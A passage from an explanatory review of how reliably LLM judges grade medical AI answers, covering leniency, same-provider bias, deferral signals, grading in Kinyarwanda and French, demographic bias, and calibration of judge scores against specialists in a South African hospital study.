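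Physicians also had reasons to abstain that don't apply to a model. Eight of the ten work in neurology departments, while the examination covers all of medicine. Abstentions may have risen with difficulty partly because a physician who doesn't know a topic will probably both call the question hard and abstain. The physicians agreed only weakly on which questions were hard.

Never abstaining is not necessarily a flaw in a judge. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of answers, and nothing in its verdicts showed which answers a physician should check.

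The wording of the option may also have discouraged abstention. In *CLEAR* (2026), a study of models answering medical questions, models abstained most when the option was worded as a rejection of the available answers, less when it was an admission of uncertainty, and least when it was a request for help. MedQADE's option, which amounts to admitting a lack of expertise, resembles the wordings that models chose less often.

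### A judge that fails on the hard tenth

An invented example shows how a good average can hide poor grading of hard cases. A physician and a judge each grade 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hard, and the researchers count how often each matches the majority of other physicians:

| | 900 ordinary answers | 100 hard answers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 810 (90%) | 70 (70%) | 880 (88%) |
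| Judge | 830 (92%) | 50 (50%) | 880 (88%) |

Both match the majority on 88% of answers, roughly the same rate as physicians and Gemini 3 Flash in MedQADE. But on the hard answers the judge does no better than chance. If it abstained on all of them, it would still grade 900 answers with 92% agreement, and physicians would review only the other 100.

The published MedQADE figures do not show whether any judge failed in this way, because they combine all levels of difficulty. The hardest group contains only 4% of the questions, or about 8 of the 200 on which Philipp and colleagues measured agreement. A judge could get most of those wrong with little effect on its kappa.

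*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives a real example of how high agreement can hide a fault. Three model judges voted on whether chatbots in 95 simulated emergency consultations had given in to a patient's demands. Their majority vote agreed almost perfectly with each of two clinicians (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94). But the panel never used a separate label for chatbots that avoided the issue, which the clinicians applied to 5% and 11% of the conversations.

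### Limits of the MedQADE result

Grading a single term is much easier than grading a paragraph of advice, because a judge can grade the term largely by comparing it with the flashcard's answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a similar study, suggests that judges do this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open answers to examination questions and reached a kappa of 0.649 with medical experts. When they disagreed, the judge tended to rely on overlap with the reference answer, while the experts focused on clinically relevant errors.

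The MedQADE judges also ran on the lowest reasoning settings available, and none was its developer's strongest model. More reasoning might improve their verdicts, but it would not necessarily make them abstain. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites research in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

### Questions with half the message missing

Abstention matters for the model giving advice as well as for the judge. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to the shortened conversations, and the four models then judged all 200 responses.

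A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged that important information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. It failed if it gave a confident, definitive answer as though the information were complete. In one case, a woman who had given birth six weeks earlier asked for a three-month plan for mild depression, but the rest of her message was missing. GPT-5.5 failed because it wrote a full plan without mentioning that it might lack important details.

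Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, rated 50 of the responses without seeing which model wrote them or how the judges had rated them. The three raters found 52%, 70% and 54% of the responses appropriate. The judges' figures for the same responses were 84% for GPT-5.5, 80% for Opus, 72% for Gemini and 66% for Grok.

The judges' errors were mostly in one direction. Each cell below gives the number of responses on which the judge was too lenient, then the number on which it was too strict:

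| Judge | Against the majority of three raters | Against the stricter clinician | Against the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 9 to 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 to 3 | 16 to 2 | 8 to 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 to 3 | 12 to 2 | 8 to 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 to 4 | 9 to 2 | 5 to 7 |

The majority failed 23 of the 50 responses, and GPT-5.5 and Opus each passed 16 of those 23, so a developer who relied on either judge would have missed most of the overconfident advice.

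### How far to trust the human ratings

The two clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47) and differed on 13 of the 50 responses, where Afrasyab's vote decided the grade. The published agreement rates imply that Afrasyab sided with the stricter clinician in 10 of those cases and was never outvoted, so the majority grades are identical to Afrasyab's own. The columns for the two clinicians are therefore better evidence. They support the finding that GPT-5.5 is lenient and, less firmly, that Opus is, but whether Gemini and Grok are lenient depends on which clinician is right.

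Perhaps neither clinician is wrong. Afrasyab suggests that one clinician may expect a chatbot to ask for clarification before giving advice, while the other accepts conditional advice that acknowledges uncertainty. The criterion does not specify which approach is correct, and it gives no credit for safe interim advice.

Some of the deletions were also flawed. The 50 responses came from 33 different shortened messages, of which 14 could still be answered and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help rather than clinical advice. By Afrasyab's own assessment, 28 responses concerned clinical questions that lacked necessary information. On those, the judges' average pass rate was 29 points above the majority's, compared with 21 points for all 50, so the flawed deletions do not explain the judges' leniency.

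### Why more judges did not help

Pooling the judges made the result less dependent on any one of them, but not more valid. When a response needed acceptance from at least two of the four judges to pass, the panel was too lenient on 16 responses and too strict on 1, compared with the stricter clinician. The panel did about as badly as Opus or GPT-5.5 alone because the judges largely made the same lenient errors.

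Requiring all four judges to accept a response reduced the lenient errors to 8 and raised the strict ones to 3. Grok alone did about as well, with 9 lenient and 2 strict errors. Against the more lenient clinician, the unanimous rule produced 5 lenient and 9 strict errors, so it partly replaced leniency with strictness. The stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 responses that all four judges accepted.

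### Judges from the same provider

The study originally used GPT-5.5 as its only judge. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own responses as overconfident, the lowest rate after Opus's. With the three judges from other companies, its rate was 30%, higher than Grok's (21%) and close to Gemini's (33%).

Part of the gap is general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also passed other models' responses more often than its fellow judges did. Afrasyab subtracted this:

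same-provider effect = extra leniency towards own responses - extra leniency towards other models' responses

GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own responses, while the other judges passed 70% of them. For other models' responses, its pass rate was about 5 points above the other judges'. GPT-5.5 was therefore about 11 points more lenient toward its own responses than toward other models', whereas MedQADE's measure would have given 16 points.

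With only 50 conversations, the effect for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance. Across all four judges, the p-value was 0.04, the lowest this test could produce with that number. Each company supplied only one model, so the study cannot show whether a judge favours its provider's models in general or just its own style. Dropping any one judge from the panel left the ranking unchanged, so the practical mistake was to use GPT-5.5 as the only judge of its own output.

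### Leniency is not universal

A second study by the same physician found the opposite error. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, flag unsafe overconfidence in answers to clinical questions that often lacked important details. The model flagged 44% of 120 answers, while a majority of three physicians flagged 6.7%. In a separate sample, the model flagged all six answers that the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones, or about four false alarms for each unsafe answer.

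Claude Sonnet 5 was much less strict with the same instructions. The two judges disagreed on 1,162 of 3,534 answers, and GPT-5.4-nano rated the answer unsafe in all but 15 of those cases. Two clinicians reviewed 46 of the disputed answers and agreed with Sonnet on all 46.

The choice of judge also changed the apparent benefit of a safety measure. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to list missing evidence and avoid definitive advice without it. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by 13.1 points when Sonnet was.

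The wording of the criterion may explain some of the reversal. In the first study, a response passed if it did any one of three cautious things. Under one version of the second study's definition, an answer can fail for omitting just one cautious step, such as asking for missing information. When categories are clearly defined, a judge may be neither too lenient nor too strict. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, for example, the judge rated a system's overall performance about as favourably as the physicians did. A developer therefore cannot make a safety judge stricter on the assumption that it is too lenient.

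### What deferral could achieve

Deferring to physicians requires knowing which verdicts are likely to be wrong, but not the direction of the bias. In the example of 1,000 answers, the judge made 120 errors. Physicians would correct about 12 of these errors if they were sent 100 random answers, and 50 if they were sent the 100 hard ones. The benefit depends on how well the hard answers can be identified.

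The main cost is physicians' time. At the prices Croxford and colleagues estimated for record summaries, a model could grade 1,000 summaries for about $50, while having physicians review 100 of them would cost about $5,000. A second judge or a few repeated runs would add little, so a better signal can pay for itself by reducing unnecessary reviews.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed the idea for general chatbots. A cheaper model grades first, and a stronger one takes over when the first model's confidence is low. The researchers set the confidence threshold using a sample of human verdicts, which let them guarantee a chosen level of agreement with humans. On one set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with humans, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict in almost 80% of cases. In medicine, the evidence is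 thinner and mostly comes from tasks other than grading whole answers.

### Disagreement between judges

The simplest sign of an uncertain grade is a split vote. In Afrasyab's first study, the four judges disagreed on 13 of the 50 responses. If a physician who shared the stricter clinician's standard had decided those 13, the panel's errors would have dropped from 17 to 8. That is fewer than the 11 errors under the unanimous rule, but a physician would have to grade about a quarter of the responses. The remaining 8 errors are the overconfident responses that all four judges accepted.

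*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this signal on single claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rechecked 300 of the accepted claims, at less than a cent each, and disputed 11. An internist reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the others without seeing the models' verdicts, and judged 3 of the 11 disputed claims wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the 89 undisputed ones (2.2%).

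A disputed claim was thus about twelve times as likely to be wrong, although the ratio is very uncertain with so few errors. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second judge could catch most of the remaining errors, but their sample contained a disproportionate number of disputed claims. If 2.2% of the 289 undisputed claims are wrong, the full set of 300 contains six or seven errors in addition to the 3 among the disputed claims. Reviewing only the 11 disputed claims would catch about a third of all errors, which is still a good result for so little checking.

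### Repeated sampling

Researchers can also run one judge several times and defer the cases on which its verdict changes. Masimov and colleagues ran their whole system three times. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, and the three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents per question.

The gain may overstate the value of rechecking, since each run seems to have started with a new answer and some errors may have appeared in only one of the answers. The confirmed errors also included only those the system had flagged at least once, so the true detection rates are lower. About half of the flagged claims were not real errors, which would add to the physicians' workload.

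Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it makes every time. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer medical examination questions eight times each. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong in 13.4% of cases, and in 79% on a set of expert-level questions. When shown evidence against its unanimous answer, the model abandoned 14% to 27% of wrong answers and 3% to 6% of correct ones. The same challenge might help expose a grading model's consistent errors, but the study tested it only on a model answering questions.

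### Stated confidence

Asking a model judge to rate its confidence takes almost no extra effort. However, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes model judges as systematically overconfident, and if a judge's confidence is high for every verdict, physicians can't use it to decide which verdicts to review first.

Stated confidence did help in a study of cancer records, though less than a measure based on clinicians' own decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had a model sort patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy. They calculated how many patients clinicians would have to review to bring the remaining error down to 5%:

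| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on earlier clinician decisions first | 44.6% |

For 1,000 patients, the method based on clinicians' decisions would require 176 fewer reviews than using stated confidence, but clinicians would still have to review almost half of the patients.

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a model extracted details from clinical trial protocols. Reviewers found errors in 5 of the 40 items the model was least confident about and in none of 24 randomly chosen items. This difference could be due to chance, and the other 35 low-confidence items needed no correction.

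Some models also output *token probabilities*, the probability they assigned to each piece of text they produced. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, these separated correct from incorrect examination answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. These results don't show whether token probabilities would also identify a judge's wrong verdicts on longer medical text.

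### Checking the cases that no signal flags

None of these studies had physicians review a medical judge's doubtful verdicts on whole answers and measured how much the final grades improved. Philipp and colleagues recommend such a test, in which researchers would report the share of answers the judge grades itself and its error rate on them. Both figures are needed because a judge that defers 90% of answers to physicians may be very accurate on the rest but saves them little work.

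Physicians would also need to review a random sample of the verdicts that no signal flagged. The cardiology study relied entirely on such a sample to estimate that most of the remaining errors were in undisputed claims. A hospital that reviewed only the disputed claims would find errors in about one in four of them and might conclude that its checks were working, but it would miss the larger number of errors in claims that both models had accepted.

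## Answers for health workers in Rwanda: language and patient groups

When model judges and clinicians graded answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers, the best judge matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. The judges did worse in Kinyarwanda, the country's most widely spoken language, than in English. Studies from other settings suggest that a judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answer, and that judges can miss differences in how a chatbot treats women and men.

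### Where the questions came from

Community health workers provide basic care close to patients' homes, usually after brief training. Rwanda has about 60,000 of them. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 of these workers recorded questions about typical patients over three weeks. They spoke in Kinyarwanda and described the patient's symptoms and history, their own assessment, and what they had done or advised. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, for example those with too little information for a clinician to answer, and kept 5,609. Linguists checked the transcripts and English translations.

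Local general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, as did five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. The researchers drew 524 questions at random for grading, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six senior doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, adapted from those Google used for its medical model Med-PaLM 2:

- **Medical content:** agreement with medical consensus, accurate knowledge, irrelevant content, omission of important information
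- **Reasoning and communication:** understanding of the question, logical reasoning, clear communication
- **Harm:** how severe it could be and how likely it is
- **Setting and patient:** understanding of the local context, potential for demographic bias

Local stakeholders helped shape the last two criteria. A judge can assess logical reasoning from the text alone, but assessing local context requires other information, such as which drugs and tests a Rwandan health worker can obtain.

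Two doctors separately scored each answer and then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not resolve these differences, leaving 506.

Grading cost $9.17 per question-answer pair. Even at a tenth of that price, checking the answers would cost more than $13 million a year if every health worker in Rwanda asked one question each working day. This expense explains the interest in using models as judges.

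### Severe and lenient judges

*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams et al., 2025) compared how five models and six clinicians graded answers to the Rwandan questions, some written by people and some by models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with "human-equivalent" evaluations on four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. Panels designed to balance these biases reached equivalence on only one more criterion.

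The small gain is less surprising than it may seem, because averaging a severe and a lenient judge can correct the mean score without correcting the individual grades. Suppose clinicians and two judges score four answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Clinicians | Severe judge | Lenient judge | Average of the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
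| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Mean** | **3.5** | **2.5** | **4.5** | **3.5** |

The average of the two judges' scores has the same mean as the clinicians' scores, but it rates the worst answer the same as the best. If a health service sent every answer scoring below 3 to a doctor, it would send D based on the clinicians' scores. Based on the severe judge's scores, it would send D and also B, which is a false alarm. Based on the two-judge average, it would send nothing, so in this example the average is less useful than the severe judge alone.

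Averaging the two judges' scores would correct both the individual scores and their mean if one judge scored every answer a point too low and the other a point too high. But calibration against physicians' scores, the subject of the next section, could remove such a constant error without a second judge.

### Grading in Kinyarwanda and other languages

Both the judges' performance and their cost-effectiveness fell substantially when Williams and colleagues gave them Kinyarwanda text. Part of the extra cost probably arises because Kinyarwanda takes more *tokens*, the short pieces that models split text into and developers charge for. In Rutunda's study, the models' answers to health workers averaged 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, with similar numbers of words.

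A model that writes acceptable Kinyarwanda may still grade it poorly. In Rutunda and colleagues' study, the doctors scored the models' Kinyarwanda answers only 0.15 points lower on average than the English ones, excluding Meditron-70B, a medical model whose Kinyarwanda output was unusable.

One possible remedy is to translate each answer into English before grading it. Translation quality may no longer be the main obstacle, since the linguists left about 96% of GPT-4o's translations of the health workers' questions unchanged. However, a judge that reads only the English version cannot assess whether the Kinyarwanda wording is clear to the health worker who has to follow it. A translation error could also make a safe answer look dangerous, or the reverse.

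Research outside medicine has found similar weaknesses. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether LLM judges reach the same verdicts in different languages. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English no better than chance (kappa 0.002).

The grading format may also matter. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study in which models and people agreed fairly well when comparing two answers but less when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Grading in medicine usually involves scoring single answers.

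Languages other than English are not always a problem. The best judge of the German examination answers came close to the physicians, but German is well represented in models' training text, and those answers were only a word or short term long.

Developers already use model judges for multilingual medical tests. *HealMed* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 as the judge and gives it a question and reference answer that experts have verified in the target language. The reference answer should help the judge grade completeness, but the judge doesn't rely on it to grade clinical consensus, appropriateness and safety. Its grades on those three criteria would need a separate check against physicians' grades in each language.

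### A French test of five models' answers

Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, asked judges the narrower question of whether a French medical answer was equivalent to the reference answer. Five fairly small models each answered 100 questions. A physician specialising in neurovascular medicine labelled all 500 answers and accepted 150. The researchers gave the judges instructions in English because they thought the judges' French might be uneven.

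The counts and kappas below follow from the published figures:

| Judge | Agreement with physician | Equivalent answers accepted (of 150) | Other answers accepted (of 350) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B | 77.6% | 84 | 46 | 0.45 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.8% | 108 | 99 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 66 | 35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.6% | 48 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 147 | 262 | 0.15 |
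| *Always "not equivalent"* | *70.0%* | *0* | *0* | *0* |

GPT-5.1 rejected about two thirds of the answers that the physician accepted. This strictness is hard to see in its agreement rate, because a program that rejected every answer would have agreed with the physician on 70% of them. MedGemma 27B, a Google model adapted to medicine, accepted more of the good answers but also many more of the bad ones.

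Some of GPT-5.1's strictness may be justified. One question asked which instruments a doctor can use for indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat. The reference answer listed a small mirror and a flexible scope passed through the nose. The physician accepted a long answer that included placing an otoscope, an instrument for examining ears, reasoning that it indirectly covered the essential means. A judge could reasonably have rejected that answer. A second clinician labelled only 10 of the 500 answers and agreed with the physician on 9, so the study provides little evidence of how often physicians would differ on such cases.

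### How the author of the answer changed the result

Belmadani and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy varied with the model that had written the answer. The effect is easiest to see in how many of each model's 100 answers the physician and the judges accepted, again calculated from the published figures:

| Answers from | Average length (characters) | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 80B | MedGemma 27B |
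|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 |
| Llama 13B, medical version | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 |
| Qwen 4B, medical version | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 accepted 10 answers each from Gemma 3 4B and the medical version of Qwen, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the two models were equally good. The physician accepted 35 from Gemma and 15 from Qwen. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the medical Llama last, although the physician accepted almost twice as many answers from it as from the medical Qwen. Adding a constant to a judge's acceptance rates would not correct either comparison.

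GPT-5.1's grades do not fit well with the researchers' suggestion that it and Gemini tend to reject concise answers. Of the answers that the physician accepted, GPT-5.1 passed 28% of the medical Llama's and 29% of Gemma's, though Gemma's were about 15 times as long. Gemini passed only 24% of the medical Llama's accepted answers but 47% of the medical Qwen's, which were also short, so something other than length may have lowered the Llama's pass rate.

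Belmadani and colleagues also report that Qwen 80B favoured answers from its own family, but the evidence is weak. They base this on Qwen 80B grading Qwen 4B's answers most accurately, with an F1 of 0.67. MedGemma 27B also did best on those answers, with the same F1, so they may have been easier to grade.

### Training a small judge

Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model small enough to run on modest hardware, was extremely lenient at first, accepting 409 of the 500 answers. The researchers tried to correct this with 184 training examples. Of these, 100 were answers to other questions, labelled by a clinician. They made another 42 wrong answers by swapping answers between questions, and 42 right ones by having GPT-4o reword the reference.

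They first fine-tuned Phi to reproduce the labels, which raised its agreement with the physician from 47.0% to 54.2%. They then used reinforcement learning, which raised agreement to 71.4%. In this stage, Phi gave several verdicts on each example and received +1 for each correct one and -1 for each wrong one, with a small bonus for the right format. Both stages seem to have been necessary, since reinforcement learning alone reached only 54.0%.

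Most of the gain came from Phi becoming stricter. It correctly rejected 174 more answers but correctly accepted 52 fewer, and its final agreement was only 1.4 percentage points higher than a program that rejects everything would achieve. Kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.36, which suggests that Phi also became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but the evidence is inconclusive. In permutation tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce such a gain, the p-values were 0.11 for correlation with the physician and 0.13 for F1.

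The researchers also ran a bootstrap test, which recalculates the gain on random resamples of the answers, and obtained p-values of about 0.5. These p-values can be ignored because the test counts how often the resampled gain is at least as large as the observed one, which happens about half the time whether or not the gain is real.

The training also did not clearly make Phi fairer between models, although Belmadani and colleagues conclude that it did. Phi's correlation with the physician became more even across the five models, but its F1 became less even. Before training, Phi was too lenient to all five models, and afterwards it was too lenient to some and too severe to others. The trained Phi accepted 64 of Qwen 4B's answers, where the physician accepted 37, and only 11 of the medical Llama's, where the physician accepted 29.

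Training on a few hundred labels therefore seems enough to correct a very lenient judge, but it does not yet seem to make comparisons between models fair. A hospital would need to check the trained judge on answers from each model it plans to compare.

### Differences between patient groups

The Rwandan criteria include demographic bias, which is hard to detect from a single answer. If a chatbot tells a woman with chest pain to rest and see her doctor this week, the advice may just look cautious or careless. The bias becomes visible when the same chatbot sends a man with identical symptoms to the emergency department.

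Pan (2025), in *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications*, gave GPT-4 pairs of medical questions that differed only in the patient's gender. Human annotators found that answers to questions originally about women more often recommended supportive resources, while those about men more often advised emergency care. The model also tended to play down urgency for women and raise it for men.

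Pan then tested whether language models could replace the human annotators. The models' annotations differed from the human ones in various ways, particularly on errors and on which of two answers was more urgent. GPT-4 also treated women and men differently on urgency, so the models were a poor substitute for human annotators on one of the most important points.

*The Biased Oracle* (2025) reports a similar pattern for empathy. Human raters found GPT's answers to African women less emotionally empathetic than its answers to European women, but GPT and Claude, as judges, gave the two groups similar scores. This is weak evidence because the published test statistics imply only about 20 ratings. In so small a sample, a judge's scores may reflect part of the gap that human raters found without showing a significant difference.

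People also differ in how much bias they notice. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of paired answers to questions that differed in details such as the patient's identity, and health equity specialists reported it in 18.3%. The margins of error overlap, but the gap suggests that a judge could agree closely with physicians and still miss bias that specialists would report. Researchers who want a judge to detect bias should probably show it both answers in a pair and include health equity specialists among the people whose ratings it is compared with.

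### Are clinicians the right standard?

Williams and colleagues describe expert clinicians as highly inconsistent raters and suggest that the field may need to rethink what "correct" means when it evaluates medical AI.

The Rwandan ratings give some support to this view. Even after discussion, two doctors' scores for the same answer could differ by a full point, more than the 0.83 points by which Gemini 2 Flash outscored local general practitioners on average. Averaging over hundreds of answers makes that comparison reliable, but a single score is weak evidence that a judge is wrong. The doctors may also have been biased. Rutunda and colleagues suggest that they favoured the models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' brief ones.

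The clinicians' inconsistency cannot explain all of the judges' errors, though. Random disagreement among clinicians would lower every judge's agreement with them, but it would not make GPT-5 consistently harsher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same material. At least one of the two judges must be biased, whatever the correct scores are.

A better standard would probably differ by criterion. For medical consensus, researchers could check answers against Rwanda's treatment guidelines, which would leave less to individual opinion. People who know the work, including health workers, would still need to judge local context and clear communication. For harm, the most direct evidence would be what happens to patients after a health worker follows the advice. Rutunda and colleagues report that field studies of such outcomes are under way.

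## South African hospital diagnoses: correcting scores with physician ratings

In a study at a South African hospital, three model judges scored diagnoses about one point lower than specialists did on a five-point scale, but agreed fairly well with them on which diagnoses were better. The researchers used the specialists' scores to correct the judges' scores, which removed the average difference. Such corrections can fail when the judge's errors change, or when those errors differ between the systems being compared.

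### The hospital cases and two groups of specialists

The cases come from VALID, a study of 539 patient records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used the records to compare AI models with the hospital's ward doctors. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) examined the LLM judges that did most of the grading.

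Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of the cases. For each, they agreed on a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis (the conditions that could have explained the symptoms on admission) and their reasoning. They then scored a randomly chosen AI model's diagnosis of the same patient against their own. They also scored 30 of the ward doctors' diagnoses, for a total of 330. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis, clinical reasoning and patient safety.

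Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 3,334 diagnoses on the same scales, and the judge panel's score was the average of the three. The judges received the diagnosis to be graded and the specialists' diagnosis as a reference answer, but not the patient's record. Rouillard and colleagues write that the judges also received the specialists' reasoning, but Bassett and colleagues write that they did not.

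A second group of specialists re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses using the same limited information as the judges. This group is the fairer comparison for the judges because the first group knew each case in detail and had written the reference answer.

### Severe scores in roughly the right order

| Score | Judge panel: points below first specialists | Re-scoring specialists: points below first specialists | Judge panel: rank correlation | Re-scoring specialists: rank correlation |
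|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.27 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The judges were clearly harsh. They rarely gave a 5, and they matched the first specialists' score exactly in only 20% to 32% of cases, compared with 30% to 37% for the re-scoring specialists. Random variation cannot explain an average difference of this size over 330 diagnoses.

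The re-scoring specialists also gave lower scores than the first group on all four scales, although with 30 diagnoses only the gap for reasoning was statistically significant. Some of the judges' severity may therefore come from seeing only the diagnoses and not the patient's record. When two diagnoses conflict, the missing record may make it harder to tell whether the second was a reasonable conclusion. The first specialists may also have been generous.

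The judge panel's rank correlations were higher than the re-scoring specialists' on every scale. Rouillard and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing random resamples of the same 30 diagnoses. The panel had the higher correlation in 99.7% of resamples for reasoning but in only 76% for the diagnosis itself, so its lead on diagnosis is uncertain. Averaging three judges also removes some noise, but each judge alone still reached a correlation of about 0.64 for the diagnosis.

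### Isotonic regression step by step

The simplest correction would add the average shortfall to every score. *Isotonic regression* lets the size of the correction vary along the scale, on the condition that a higher judge score never becomes a lower corrected score. An invented example with four judge scores shows how it works:

| Judge's score | Physicians' average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
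| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

1. Sort the physician-scored diagnoses by the judge's score.
2. Average the physicians' scores at each level. Here the averages are 1.5, 3.2, 2.8 and 4.1.
3. Look for neighbours in the wrong order. The average falls from 3.2 to 2.8 although the judge's score rises from 2 to 3.
4. Pool those neighbours. If both groups are the same size, each gets the average of 3.2 and 2.8, which is 3.0. A larger group would count for more.
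5. Repeat until the averages never fall.

Any new diagnosis that the judge scores 4 now gets 4.1. A score between two levels gets a value in between, so 3.5 becomes 3.55.

This correction removes an offset between the judge's scores and the physicians' scores, because the corrected scores are averages of physician scores, but it cannot reverse a wrong ranking. Suppose the judge gives a safe diagnosis 3 and a dangerous one 4, while physicians give them 5 and 2. The corrected scores are 3.0 and 4.1, so the dangerous diagnosis still scores higher. A different curve from judge scores to corrected scores could at best make them tie, because the method does not allow the curve to fall. Two diagnoses with the same judge score also always get the same corrected score, however differently physicians rate them.

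Rouillard and colleagues fitted 12 curves, one for each judge on each scale, and then averaged the three judges' corrected scores. They tested the method by cross-validation, dividing the diagnoses into five groups, fitting the curves on four and applying them to the fifth, then rotating the groups. They considered their sample too small to fine-tune a judge, although *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* reports improving a small judge with only 93 physician-scored responses.

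### What calibration improved

Calibration removed the average offset on all four scales. It also reduced the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical difference from the specialists' scores that gives large misses extra weight. The middle column below is calculated from the published figures and shows the error that would remain if the researchers had only added a constant to every score:

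| Score | Before calibration | With a constant added | With isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Patient safety | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.33 |

Most of the gain came from removing the offset, which could have been done by subtracting one number per scale. The corrected scores were still off by a point or more on a typical diagnosis. As expected, the rank correlations hardly changed.

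After calibration, the judge panel had a smaller error than the re-scoring specialists on the 30 shared diagnoses in at least 94% of resamples on every scale. This comparison favours the judges, because the researchers had adjusted the judges' scores to the first specialists' habits but had not adjusted the re-scoring specialists' scores.

The researchers also ranked eight of the diagnosing systems by a weighted average of the scores. After calibration, the judge panel's Kendall's tau with the specialists' ranking rose from 0.78 to 0.82. With eight systems, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.07, so the rise is too small to count as an improvement. The lowest tau among the individual judges fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The rankings were already good before calibration, and there is little sign that calibration improved them.

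### What calibration can hide

Calibration roughly halved the differences between systems. On the weighted average, GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 points higher than the ward doctors before calibration and 0.44 points higher after it. Bassett and colleagues explain that calibration raises the scores while the maximum stays at 5, which leaves less room for them to differ.

A judge's random errors also shrink the differences between systems' corrected scores. If a judge scored diagnoses at random, physicians' average scores would be about the same at every judge score. Isotonic regression would then give every diagnosis nearly the same corrected score, and the systems would nearly tie. A partly informative judge shrinks the differences less, but the calibrated gaps in VALID may still be smaller than the real ones.

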